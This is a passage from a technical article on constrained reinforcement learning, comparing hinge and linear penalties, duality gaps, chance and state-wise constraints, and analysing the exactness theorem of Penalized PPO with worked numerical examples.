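In the theorem, B bounds each difference separately, but when there are several requirements, this derivation needs a bound on the length of the whole vector of differences. In the monitoring problem, |gₖ|² is at most 5/9, so the loss is at most 0.14 for η = 0.5 and 0.014 for η = 0.05.

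However, a smaller step size lets a larger shortfall accumulate. Unless the maximum with zero takes effect, λᵢ equals η times the accumulated shortfall in region i, measured in blocks. The multipliers have to reach about 1 before the agent changes its behavior, so the shortfall settles near 1/η, which is 2 blocks for η = 0.5 and 20 for η = 0.05. This shortfall has a negligible effect on a long-run average but could matter in a short deployment.

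The agent also has to keep measuring its costs and updating the multipliers for as long as it operates. The designer cannot stop the updates and keep the latest policy, because that policy may always stay in R₁. Averaging all the policies from the run would give a valid fixed policy, but storing every network is impractical, and averaging the networks' parameters instead would not give a valid policy.

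Ordinary primal-dual training produces the same switching, but with a longer delay because the network has to relearn its behavior each time. In the monitoring problem, the policy changed about 8,000 rollouts after λ₁ passed 1.

The paper also tested the augmented method on a continuous version, where an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions of a square. After a million training iterations, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement. These were long runs of a simple task, so they support the long-run guarantee but provide little evidence about short deployments.

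### Why the hinge escapes the counterexample

A fixed hinge penalty solves the monitoring problem without any change to the state. Let x₀, x₁ and x₂ be the shares of time in the three states, and let vᵢ = max(0, 1/3 − xᵢ) be the shortfall in region i. The shares add up to 1, so

x₀ = 1/3 + (1/3 − x₁) + (1/3 − x₂) ≤ 1/3 + v₁ + v₂.

The hinge-penalized score, x₀ − κ(v₁ + v₂), is therefore at most 1/3 − (κ − 1)(v₁ + v₂). For any κ above 1, a policy scores 1/3 only if it has no shortfall and spends a third of its time in R₀. With κ = 2, alternating between R₀ and R₁ scores 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6. Several policies still tie for the best score, but they all solve the constrained problem.

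No per-step reward can reproduce the effect of the hinge penalty, because expected cumulative reward is linear in the occupancy measure and the hinge is not. In the running example with κ = 2, the policies p = 0, p = 0.3 and p = 0.6 have hinge-penalized scores of 0, 0.3 and 0. Any per-step reward would give the middle policy the average of the scores it gives the other two, so it could not rank the middle policy above both.

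The hinge can instead be written as a linear penalty whose weight depends on the policy:

κ · max(0, J_C − d) = max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ κ of λ(J_C − d).

Under the hinge, the weight is zero for a policy below the limit and κ for a policy above it. Szepesvári uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why it matters that the weight responds to the policy. Every strategy breaks even against an opponent who always chooses uniformly at random, but only the equal mixture is safe against an opponent who can respond to the player's strategy. The hinge resembles the opponent who responds, while a fixed weight of λ* resembles the one who always plays at random.

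Szepesvári suggests an algorithm based on the same idea, which updates the multiplier much faster than the policy. In a small noiseless simulation with one state and two actions, it reached the constrained optimum. When the multiplier was updated more slowly than the policy, the policy kept oscillating between the two deterministic choices. Szepesvári had not seen a complete analysis of the method and noted that the best multiplier for a policy that breaks the limit is infinite. The hinge avoids this by capping the weight at κ.

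Each gradient step on the hinge is an ordinary reinforcement learning step, with reward r when the policy's average cost is below the limit and r − κc when it is above. The same action in the same state can therefore have a different value later in training. At the limit, every weight from 0 to κ gives a valid subgradient. If κ exceeds λ*, these include the subgradient for λ*, which is zero at p = 0.3 in the running example. At other values of p between 0 and 1, gradient steps on the hinge move the policy toward the limit, while a fixed weight of 1 does not move it.

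### What per-step rewards can express

The example with three values of p is a case of a more general theorem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study objectives that rank policies by several expected cumulative rewards. They prove that a single Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can rank every pair of policies the same way as such an objective only if the objective amounts to a fixed linear weighting of the original rewards.

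One of their examples ranks policies that meet a limit by reward, and all others by how close they come to meeting it. No Markov reward reproduces this ranking, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the limit. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) also show that stationary rewards cannot express goals that are convex functions of the state-action distribution. They include constrained problems in this class.

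Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking of policies to match because training rarely finds a global optimum, so the order of the other policies matters too. Rewards can express more if only the optimum has to match, since any deterministic stationary policy is the unique optimum for some Markov reward. A policy that randomizes is never the unique optimum, because whenever it is optimal, so is every policy that uses only the same actions in each state. These results do not prevent gradient training, since Skalse and Abate point out that policy gradients can optimize any differentiable function of several expected rewards. The hinge is differentiable everywhere except at the limit.

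Szepesvári takes CMDPs as evidence against the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies the preferences for which the hypothesis holds, without accepting or rejecting it. These are the preferences that satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth axiom about how preferences combine over time.

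A limit on average cost violates the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if a designer prefers outcome A to outcome B, then replacing some chance of A with the same chance of B is never an improvement. In the running example, the designer prefers a policy that always chooses the safe option to one that always chooses the risky option, because always choosing the risky option breaks the limit. Yet replacing 30 percent of the safe choices with risky ones is an improvement.

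A defender of the hypothesis could reply that this preference is irrational and that the designer should decide how much reward a unit of cost is worth. If that amount is fixed, the linear penalty is the right objective, and its ties are harmless because the tied policies are equally good. But many limits are budgets for a whole fleet or a long period, such as a cap on total energy use. The value of one more risky action then depends on how many the policy already takes, so independence poorly describes what the designer wants.

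### When a deterministic policy is good enough

Another reply is that designers often do not want random policies. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and argues that deterministic policies are more predictable and make several agents easier to coordinate. Szepesvári adds that random decisions are hard to explain or justify to the people they affect.

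With one limit, every policy that maximizes the linearly penalized reward at λ* satisfies J_R − λ*(J_C − d) = P(0), where P(0) is the best constrained reward. In a finite CMDP, at least one of these policies is deterministic and stays within the limit. If it leaves an amount s of the limit unused, it earns P(0) − λ*s, so a designer who uses it gives up λ*s in reward.

In the version of the running example with a third action that has reward 0.8 and cost 0.2, the best random policy earns 0.825, and always taking the third action earns 0.8. The loss of 0.025 is λ* = 0.25 times the unused 0.1 of the cost limit. Any linear weight between 0.25 and 4 selects this action, so the designer does not need to know λ* accurately. In the original example, the only safe deterministic policy leaves the whole limit unused and loses the entire reward of 0.3. Szepesvári notes that in the worst case, the loss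 can equal the difference between the best and the worst policy.

A linear penalty can also miss the best deterministic policy. Suppose the third action has reward 0.2 and cost 0.3, which makes it the best permitted choice for an agent that cannot randomize. It beats the safe action only if w is below 2/3 and the risky action only if w is above 8/7, so no weight makes it optimal. With a hinge penalty, it is the best of the three actions for any κ above 8/7.

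Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard in general, but McMahan shows that approximation is easier. The method reverses the problem by searching for the lowest-cost policy that earns at least a given reward. It adds the reward the agent still has to earn to the state, and rounds it to keep the calculation small. For a finite problem with known transition probabilities, it finds a policy in polynomial time that respects the cost limit and is close to the best deterministic one. However, that policy needs the augmented state, and its reward may be far below that of the best randomized policy.

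By Feinberg and Piunovskiy's theorem, deterministic policies can do as well as randomized ones in continuous problems with enough natural randomness. Rozada and colleagues, who build on that theorem, caution that the optimal multiplier may still not identify an optimal policy. If the agent in the running example sees a random number before it acts, the deterministic rule that exactly reaches the limit is optimal. But with a linear weight of 1, that rule scores the same as always taking the risky action.

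## Penalizing each violation instead of the average

The hinge penalty compares a policy's average cost with the limit. A programmer could instead compute the hinge for each episode and then average the results, but that is a different optimization problem. In the running example with a limit of 0.3, an episode with the safe action has no excess cost, and an episode with the risky action exceeds the limit by 0.7. The average hinge is 0.7p, so the objective becomes

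p − 0.7κp = (1 − 0.7κ)p.

Like the linear penalty, this objective is linear in p, so its optimum jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 as κ passes 1/0.7, or about 1.43. No value of κ makes p = 0.3 the unique optimum.

The difference arises because the hinge is convex. If C is the cost of one episode, then

E[max(0, C − d)] ≥ max(0, E[C] − d),

an inequality that also causes Jensen bias when the hinge uses a small batch's average cost. At p = 0.3 the right-hand side is zero, but the left-hand side is 0.21.

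A per-episode hinge is appropriate when every episode has its own budget. Suppose an episode consists of ten choices between the safe and the risky action, with a budget of 3. A policy that takes the risky action with probability 0.3 each time meets the budget on average, but exceeds it in 35 percent of episodes. A policy that keeps count of its risky actions and stops after three earns the same average reward of 3 and never exceeds the budget. Each further risky action would add 1 to the reward and κ to the penalty, so the per-episode hinge makes such policies optimal for any κ above 1.

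The policy's choices must depend on how much of the budget it has spent, so designers add the remaining budget to the state. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) compares two penalties for this setup. Sauté RL applies a constant penalty of −n once the budget is gone, however large the excess. A 2024 method by Jiang and colleagues subtracts nothing until the budget is exceeded. It then subtracts a weight times the entire cost so far, followed by the same weight times each new cost. In the ten-choice example, the fourth risky action triggers a penalty of four times the weight. This jump lowers the threshold for the weight from 1 to 0.7, because ten risky actions now score 10 minus ten times the weight, which must be less than 3.

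### Four requirements

Designers use the word "safe" for at least four requirements, and a finite weight can do something different for each.

| Requirement | Condition | Penalty that can be exact at a finite weight |
|---|---|---|
| Limited average cost | J_C ≤ d | Hinge on the average cost |
| Limited probability of violation | Pr(any violation in an episode) ≤ δ | Hinge on that probability |
| A limit in every state | Expected future cost ≤ δ from each state | Separate hinge for each state, if suitable bounded multipliers exist |
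| No violation at all | Pr(any violation) = 0 | Fixed penalty per violation, if the agent can stay safe from the start |

### A limit on the probability of violation

If the first violation in an episode has a cost of 1 and later ones cost nothing, the expected cumulative cost is the probability that the episode contains a violation. The duality argument for average costs therefore applies to this probability, provided the policy can observe whether a violation has already happened and some policy keeps the probability strictly below δ. A hinge penalty on the probability is then exact when its weight exceeds the multiplier. A fixed penalty for each violating episode is instead linear in the probability, and Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a fixed linear weight does not in general recover the constrained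 solution.

Memory is useful because a limit on the probability of a violation depends on the whole trajectory. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) therefore lets policies depend on trajectory parameters as well as the current state.

However, a policy under a probability limit can also lower its cost by using up its permitted violations. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) reports this in simulations where the controller minimizes an operating cost. In the simplest environment, safe trajectories under the standard formulation had an average operating cost of 16.38, while unsafe ones averaged 0.96. The paper's alternative formulation, which optimizes only the performance of safe trajectories, raised the average for unsafe trajectories to 6.85 and left that for safe ones almost unchanged at 16.23. The reported averages imply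 that about 42 percent of trajectories were unsafe under the standard policy and 39 percent under the alternative, so the alternative reduced the cost advantage of unsafe trajectories much more than their frequency.

Many designers replace the probability limit with a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. Chen and colleagues show the drawback of this replacement when an agent must stay in a safe set for a whole episode of T + 1 steps with probability at least 1 − δ. If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, the agent meets this requirement, because the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of them.

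Meeting the probability limit does not guarantee meeting the substitute limit. Suppose δ = 0.05 and an agent spends ten steps in the unsafe set in 5 percent of episodes. It meets the probability limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, ten times the substitute limit. It would have to reduce such episodes to 0.5 percent to meet the substitute limit.

Chen and colleagues bound the lost reward with the substitute problem's multiplier λ̂, measured per unit of the average share of safe steps. If P̂ is the best reward under the substitute limit and P* the best under the probability limit, then

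P̂ ≤ P* ≤ P̂ + λ̂ δ T/(T + 1).

The upper bound holds because every policy that meets the probability limit is safe, on average, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of its steps. Relaxing the substitute limit to that level changes it by δT/(T + 1), and each unit of relaxation improves the optimal value by at most λ̂. The theorem assumes that the network can represent every policy. The bound need not shrink in proportion to δ, because λ̂ also depends on δ and may grow as δ shrinks.

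Gradient training can target the probability of a violation directly. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the policy gradient that treats the violation of the whole episode as the return. At each update, its algorithm solves a small optimization problem to find a step that is close to the reward gradient and respects the constraint. The hinge appears only in the convergence proof, which uses the objective plus a weighted hinge on the expected constraint value to measure progress.

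Guaranteeing a limit on the probability of a violation can require a lot of data. In the guarantee by Mestres and colleagues, about 120,000 episodes are sufficient to estimate that probability within 0.01, with a failure chance of about 1 percent per update. The accompanying gradient bound grows with the number of network parameters. They nevertheless trained policies in simulation and ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone without retraining, though they acknowledge that the practical implementation does not meet all the theorem's assumptions.

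### When a failure penalty is exact

If costs are never negative and the limit is zero, penalizing the average is the same as penalizing each violation. The hinge on the average cost is max(0, J_C) = J_C, which equals both the linear penalty and the average of the per-episode hinges. The threshold of 1 for the running example with d = 0 therefore applies to all three.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) extends this case to long sequences of actions, under deterministic dynamics with a set of failure states. An agent that has not yet failed may be unable to avoid failing later, like a car moving too fast to stop before a wall. The paper therefore defines the viability kernel, the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. Its theorem assumes that an agent outside this kernel fails within some fixed number of steps, whatever it does. Under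 this assumption, if the penalty for failure exceeds some finite threshold, every optimal controller stays in the kernel and is also optimal for the constrained problem.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, prove a similar result with a simpler formula. An unsafe state in their model is absorbing, so the agent stays there and receives −C at every later step. Rewards elsewhere lie between r_min and r_max, and an unsafe action leads to a violation within H steps. Such an action is worth at most

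[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ),

because the agent can collect the highest reward for H steps before the penalties begin. Staying safe is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). Safe actions are therefore always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, this threshold is 0.106 per step, equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6 on entering the unsafe state. *Safe Value Functions* counts the steps slightly differently, so its formula gives at most 12.7 for the same numbers.

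The penalty must be much larger if the agent can keep earning rewards after a violation. Those rewards may be worth up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while the agent earns nothing by acting safely. A single penalty that arrives ten steps after the unsafe choice must exceed 100/0.99¹⁰, or about 111, to guarantee safety.

The threshold grows exponentially with delay. With absorbing failure and H = 500, the equivalent single penalty rises from 10.6 to about 15,100, because discounting shrinks a penalty 500 steps away to less than 1 percent of its value. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing the earliest event that makes failure inevitable.

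The required penalty also depends on the reward. In their simulation of a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, any positive penalty was enough if the only reward was for reaching the target equilibrium. A reward of 1 for being near the target position at any velocity raised the required penalty to 111, because the agent could collect that reward before failing. This simulation used γ = 0.6, so future penalties counted for little.

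Both theorems concern optimal policies, and training introduces further errors. Thomas and colleagues extend their result to a learned model by assuming that the model's set of predictions always contains the true next state. The theorem uses the worst prediction in the set. Their practical algorithm averages over predictions instead, because the worst case was too conservative and hindered exploration. In experiments on simulated robots, this algorithm had far fewer violations than several competing methods, but the theorem does not cover it.

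That algorithm also builds on soft actor-critic, a method that rewards randomness in the policy. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that no finite failure penalty is exact under such a bonus, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability. In the running example with d = 0 and an entropy bonus of weight α, the optimum is

p = 1/(1 + e^((κ−1)/α)).

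With κ = 2 and α = 0.5, the policy still takes the risky action 12 percent of the time. Reducing this to 0.1 percent requires a κ of about 4.5, or 7.9 if α = 1. A finite penalty can still make the policy's most likely action safe in every viable state, and in this example any κ above 1 does so. After training, designers often have the policy always take its most likely action, which restores safety if the theory's other assumptions hold.

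*Safe Value Functions* leaves open whether a finite penalty works when a network represents the controller. For some restricted stochastic policies, no finite penalty eliminates failures. Suppose an agent makes two choices, each risky choice earns 0.5, and failure occurs only if both are risky. If the network cannot tell the two choices apart, it takes the risky action with the same probability θ each time. Its expected reward is θ and its failure probability is θ², so with penalty weight κ the objective is θ − κθ². For κ above 1/2, the optimum is θ = 1/(2κ), so the failure probability stays positive at every finite weight. At a weight of 10, it is 0.25 percent. A policy that can distinguish the choices takes one risky and one safe action, earning 0.5 with no failures.

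### When chance makes some violation unavoidable

If random events can cause a violation under any policy, no policy satisfies the zero-violation requirement. The per-violation penalty then determines how much reward the agent will give up to reduce the probability of a violation. Suppose the safe action in the running example causes a violation with probability 0.10 and the risky action with probability 0.11, while the rewards remain 0 and 1. The safe action has the better penalized score only if κ exceeds 1/0.01 = 100. Above that weight, the agent gives up a reward of 1 in every episode to prevent an average of one violation per hundred episodes.

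A designer who can accept a violation probability of 0.105 would want p = 0.5. No fixed penalty per violation makes p = 0.5 the unique optimum, but a hinge penalty on the violation probability does for any weight above 100. When no policy can guarantee safety, Massiani and colleagues likewise recommend a limit on risk and expect failure penalties to harm performance.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, choose a different goal, the lowest attainable probability of ending in an unsafe state. They show that a policy reaches this goal if the reward for entering an unsafe state is below

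(R_min − R_max) · D/C.

D is the longest expected time until an episode ends. Each pair of policies has a state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and C, the "controllability", is the smallest of these differences across all pairs. If actions have little influence on safety, C is small and the penalty has to be large.

The formula is more useful for showing how the penalty scales than for setting an exact threshold. By the paper's definition, C is zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, which is common. And if the safest route also earns the most reward, a penalty below the threshold can still produce a safe policy, contrary to the theorem's claim that every smaller penalty produces an unsafe one whatever the task rewards. The paper's algorithm sets the penalty from the lowest and highest values the agent has predicted so far, so it doesn't need to estimate C.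 In a grid with a lava square, the learned penalty grew as the chance of a random move increased from 0 to 0.5. The failure rate also rose, because the agent started beside the lava and no penalty could remove the randomness.

### A limit in every state

An average over episodes can hide a dangerous situation that occurs rarely. A state-wise limit requires the expected future cost from each state to be at most δ. Suppose the running example has two equally likely starting states, and the risky action earns 3 in the first and 1 in the second. With an average limit of 0.3, the best policy takes the risky action 60 percent of the time in the first state and never in the second, for an average reward of 0.9. A limit of 0.3 in each state reduces the average reward to 0.6. The multipliers for the two states are 3 and 1, so a single hinge weight used for both must exceed 3.

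The states in this example are separate problems. The earlier proof of zero duality gap does not cover state-wise limits in a longer process, because the expected future cost from a state is not linear in the occupancy measure.

In 2022, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *SafeRL-Kit*, introduced state-wise Exact Penalty Optimization for autonomous driving. Their method learns two functions, Q for future reward and Q_c for future cost, and trains the policy to maximize

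E[ Q(s, π(s)) − κ · max(0, Q_c(s, π(s)) − δ) ]

over states in the stored data. Each future cost is an average, but the hinge applies to each state separately. They used δ = 0.1 and a fixed κ of 5.

The experiments covered two simulated tasks. In SpeedLimit, a car incurs a cost of 1 at each step where its speed exceeds 1.5 meters per second, and an unconstrained agent exceeded the limit at almost every step. In MetaDrive, the cost comes from collisions and leaving the road. Two of the comparison methods were Safety Layer, which adjusts unsafe actions, and Recovery RL, which switches to a second policy when the predicted risk is high. The other two were a Lagrangian method with one multiplier and Feasible Actor-Critic, which uses a network to produce a multiplier for each state.

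| Method | SpeedLimit reward | SpeedLimit cost per episode | MetaDrive success rate | MetaDrive cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Layer | 652 | 76.3 | 73% | 12.9 |
| Recovery RL | 624 | 187.1 | 78% | 14.2 |
| Lagrangian | 566 | 7.3 | 74% | 9.2 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 632 | 7.8 | 68% | 3.3 |
| State-wise exact penalty | 685 | 5.4 | 73% | 4.3 |

The exact penalty had the best reward and the lowest cost in SpeedLimit, and it was competitive in MetaDrive. When the penalty weight κ was too small, the cost sometimes did not settle, while all large enough weights gave almost identical learning curves. A fixed weight can therefore replace a network of multipliers on these two tasks. However, the policies still averaged four to five violations per episode, so the results do not show that the penalty is exact for the stated goal of zero cost.

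In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, the same group (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) soon added a second step. They keep κ = 5 in training but then correct each proposed action with up to 20 gradient steps that reduce its predicted excess cost. They explain that a penalty in the training loss often fails to enforce a hard constraint, because the required weight is unknown and the learned cost function has errors. In critically dangerous states the multiplier may be infinite, so no fixed weight is enough. The limit δ also allows some violations. With a cost of 1 per violation, δ = 0.1 allows a 10 percent chance of an immediate violation if no others follow.

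Reachability methods instead estimate whether the agent can still avoid every future violation. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn φ(s), the probability that a policy will ever violate the constraint from state s. φ(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and otherwise the average of φ over the possible next states. This recursion lets the algorithm learn φ from individual steps, much as it learns expected reward.

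In a deterministic environment, φ for the safest policy is either 0 or 1. Where φ is 0, the method maximizes reward subject to zero future cost. Where φ is 1, the method ignores reward and minimizes the discounted sum of costs. This leads the agent back to safety if a route exists and the discount factor is close enough to 1. An earlier reachability method minimized only the worst future violation, so it could allow any number of smaller ones.

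In states where no penalty can prevent a violation, switching objectives removes the need for a penalty large enough to outweigh all future reward. In a stochastic environment, however, even the safest policy may risk a violation in most states, so Ganai and colleagues replace the sharp division between safe and unsafe states with the safest policy's probability of a violation. They prove convergence to a locally optimal policy for this objective, and their experiments on simulated robots produced few or no violations.

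## Proofs for parameterized policies: global and local exactness

The duality argument shows that the hinge penalty is exact over all stochastic policies, but it gives at best an approximate guarantee for the smaller set that one network can represent. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless states a theorem that a finite weight is exact for neural policies. Its algorithm, P3O, adapts proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that improves a policy through many small updates.

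### The P3O theorem and its proof

Each update starts from the current policy π_k and its advantages. The advantage A_R(s, a) is the extra future reward from taking action a in state s instead of following π_k there, and A_C(s, a) is the extra future cost. For any new policy π,

J_R(π) − J_R(π_k) = E[A_R(s, a)] / (1−γ),

where the average runs over the states and actions that π itself visits. The same identity holds for costs, so with one limit the update's problem is

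maximize E[A_R(s, a)] subject to E[A_C(s, a)] + (1−γ)(J_C(π_k) − d) ≤ 0.

P3O replaces the constraint with a hinge penalty, which is κ times the constraint's left-hand side when that is positive and zero otherwise. According to the theorem, the penalized and constrained problems have the same optimal solutions if κ is at least the constrained problem's Lagrange multiplier λ̄, or the largest multiplier if there are several constraints.

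The proof compares the constrained optimum θ̄ with any other setting θ of the network's parameters. It uses the Lagrangian, the reward minus λ̄ times the excess cost:

1. At θ, the penalized objective is no higher than the Lagrangian, because κ ≥ λ̄ and the hinge is never smaller than the excess cost.
2. The Lagrangian at θ is no higher than the Lagrangian at θ̄.
3. At θ̄, the Lagrangian and the penalized objective both equal the reward, because either the policy exactly meets the limit or λ̄ is zero.

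Hence no θ has a better penalized objective than θ̄. The problem is the claim that θ̄ maximizes the Lagrangian. Zhang and colleagues justify it by noting that θ̄ satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, but these only make the gradient of the Lagrangian zero at θ̄. A zero gradient implies a global maximum if the Lagrangian is concave in the parameters. For a network, θ̄ could be a local maximum, a saddle point or even a local minimum.

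The proof also fails at κ = λ̄. It needs to exclude optima that break the limit, but it shows only that such a point is no better than θ̄. The two can still tie, as they do in the running example with κ = 1. Requiring κ > λ̄ fixes this error, but not the one about the Lagrangian.

A correct version of the theorem would still not describe the whole training run. If the averages were taken over the states that the new policy visits, the update's problem would be equivalent to the original constrained problem, and solving it once would finish the training. But the algorithm's data come from the old policy, so it averages over the old policy's states, which gives a surrogate problem that is accurate only near π_k. It also clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities to discourage large changes. If the penalty is exact for the surrogate, the hinge reproduces the constrained solution of one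 update, but a sequence of such updates may still not end at the constrained optimum of the task.

### Why a large weight makes the surrogate worse

P3O's other theorem bounds the error from using the old policy's states. Let δ be the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old action probabilities, a standard measure of how far apart they are. Let m be the number of limits, and let A be the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute value and for either reward or cost. The error in the penalized objective is then at most

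(1 + κm) · γA√(2δ) / (1−γ),

which is of order κm√δ. The weight appears because an active hinge multiplies any error in the estimated cost by κ.

The experiments with P3O used γ = 0.99, κ = 20 and a trust region that allows δ up to 0.01. For one limit, these values give an error bound of about 294A, although the surrogate's reward term can never exceed A. Reducing the bound to A would require a δ of about 0.0000001, or 0.00001 if κ were 1.1. The actual error is probably far below this worst case. Still, if 1 + κm is ten times larger, the same guarantee requires a δ one hundred times smaller, and therefore smaller steps.

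The designer thus needs a κ above an unknown multiplier but not far above it. Zhang and colleagues rescale the estimated advantages to a standard deviation of about 1 and report that a fixed κ then works well across tasks. In the original units, however, the effective weight is κσ_R/σ_C, where σ_R and σ_C are the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages before rescaling. These standard deviations change as the policy learns, so the effective weight can cross the exactness threshold even though κ is fixed.

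### Exactness with a duality gap

Suppose a designer can choose only among three policies, and the cost limit is 0.3. The table shows each policy's score under the linear penalty with w = 1 and under hinge penalties with two weights.

| Policy | Cost | Reward | Linear, w = 1 | Hinge, κ = 1.1 | Hinge, κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
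| Risky | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

The middle policy solves the constrained problem with a reward of 0.1. The dual function is the largest of 0.3λ, 0.1 and 1 − 0.7λ, and its minimum is 0.3 at λ = 1. The duality gap is therefore 0.2, and no linear weight makes the middle policy optimal.

The hinge is exact when 1 − 0.7κ < 0.1, or κ > 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29. This threshold is the largest average gain in reward per unit of violation, as in the general duality argument. A designer who uses the dual multiplier of 1 as the threshold instead might choose a hinge weight of 1.1, which selects the risky policy.

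A smooth network can behave almost the same way. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a safe and a risky action. Each risky action costs 0.5, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if both actions are risky. The network cannot distinguish the two choices, so it takes the risky action with the same probability θ each time. Then J_C = θ and J_R = θ², and the best permitted policy is θ = 0.3, with an expected reward of 0.09.

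At θ = 0.3 the reward rises at a rate of 0.6 per unit of cost, so the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker multiplier is 0.6. The dual multiplier is still 1. Neither is the exactness threshold. The average gain per unit of violation is

(θ² − 0.09)/(θ − 0.3) = θ + 0.3,

which reaches its maximum of 1.3 at θ = 1. With κ = 1.1, the policy θ = 1 scores 0.23 and the constrained optimum only 0.09. This contradicts the P3O theorem for either reading of its multiplier.

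A zero duality gap doesn't guarantee exactness either. In the earlier example of a network with reward θ, failure probability θ² and a limit of zero, the dual function is 1/(4λ) for λ above 1/2. It approaches the constrained optimum of 0 as λ grows, so the gap is zero, but no finite λ attains that optimum and no finite hinge weight is exact. A hinge penalty can be exact only if the average gain per unit of violation is bounded.

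### Local exactness

A penalty weight can be exact among nearby policies without being exact among all policies. In the θ² network with κ = 0.7, the policy θ = 0.3 scores better than every other θ below 0.4 but worse than every θ above 0.4. This weight is locally exact because it exceeds 0.6, but not globally exact because it is below 1.3.

A finite penalty weight can be locally exact only if the problem is calm, meaning that loosening the constraint limit slightly improves the objective at most in proportion to the loosening. *Calmness and Exact Penalization* (Burke, 1991) shows that calmness holds on a dense subset of the limits for which the problem has a solution, so even if it fails at one of these limits, it holds at others arbitrarily close to it.

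The network with failure probability θ² is an example. It is not calm when the limit is zero. For any limit d > 0, its best reward is √d, and the threshold is the slope of this function, 1/(2√d), which is 5 for d = 0.01 and 50 for d = 0.0001. Each positive limit therefore has a finite threshold, but the weight required may be too large to be useful.

Calmness is hard to check directly, so theorems usually assume a constraint qualification, a condition on the constraints near the optimum that guarantees finite multipliers. With one cost limit, it is enough that the gradient of J_C is not zero at the constrained optimum θ̄. Suppose a nearby policy exceeds the limit by v. A parameter change of length about v/|∇J_C| brings it back to the limit and lowers the reward by at most about

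|∇J_R| · v/|∇J_C| = λ̄v,

since ∇J_R = λ̄∇J_C at θ̄. The resulting policy respects the limit, so it earns no more than θ̄ does. The violating policy therefore gained at most about λ̄v, and any κ above λ̄ is locally exact. This argument needs no convexity, and it is the result that the P3O proof can support if the reward and cost are smooth and θ̄ is a constrained optimum.

*A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (Dolgopolik, 2018) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for both local and global exactness. It notes that earlier work contained almost no necessary conditions apart from calmness. Its "linear" penalty functions consist of an objective plus a weight times a penalty term, so they include the hinge. A penalty can avoid the kink by adding an extra variable to the problem, but *Smooth Exact Penalty Functions* (2018) shows that such a penalty still requires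 a form of calmness to be globally exact. Under a constraint qualification, the penalty's local optima match those of the constrained problem.

Gradient training can require a higher penalty weight than global exactness does. Above the limit, the penalized objective of the θ² network has slope 2θ − κ, where κ is the weight. A weight of 1.5 is enough for global exactness, but the slope is then positive for θ above 0.75, so training that starts there moves to θ = 1 and stays. Training moves every violating policy toward the limit only if the weight is above 2. For this network, the threshold is 0.6 for local exactness, 1.3 for global exactness and 2 for gradient training from any violating start.

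### Stationary points that break the limit

In other problems, no weight is large enough for training. Suppose an agent twice chooses between left and right, and a network that cannot tell the choices apart goes right with probability θ each time. Going left twice earns 1 and costs nothing. Going right twice earns nothing and costs 0.5, and going once each way earns nothing and costs 1. Then

J_R = (1 − θ)² and J_C = 2θ(1 − θ) + 0.5θ².

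With a limit of 0.3, the best policy is θ = 0. It has the highest possible reward and no cost, so the hinge is globally exact at every weight, including zero. But the cost rises from 0 at θ = 0 to a peak of 0.67 at θ = 2/3, then falls to 0.5 at θ = 1.

An agent that mostly goes right can therefore reduce its cost by always going right, although that policy still breaks the limit. At θ = 1 the reward has zero slope and the hinge pushes θ upward at every positive weight, so training stops there. A larger weight makes this happen from more starting points. With κ = 1, training ends at θ = 1 from any start above 0.8, and with κ = 10, from any start above 0.69. Without a penalty, training would reach the safe policy from every start below 1.

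Recent proofs exclude such points by assumption. Yang and colleagues, for example, assume that the violation has a slope of at least δ > 0 wherever a policy breaks the limit. The penalty's gradient then has length at least κδ there, so a reward gradient of length at most L cannot cancel it when κ > L/δ. (Their exact threshold adds a small term for training that stops near a stationary point.) In the θ² network, L = 2 and δ = 1, so the threshold is 2, as found above. In the left-right example, the assumption fails at θ = 2/3, where the cost has zero slope.

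They also give conditions that are easier to interpret. With one limit, suppose the lowest attainable cost is at least c below it, and every violating point satisfies

J_C(θ) − min J_C ≤ |∇J_C(θ)|²/(2μ)

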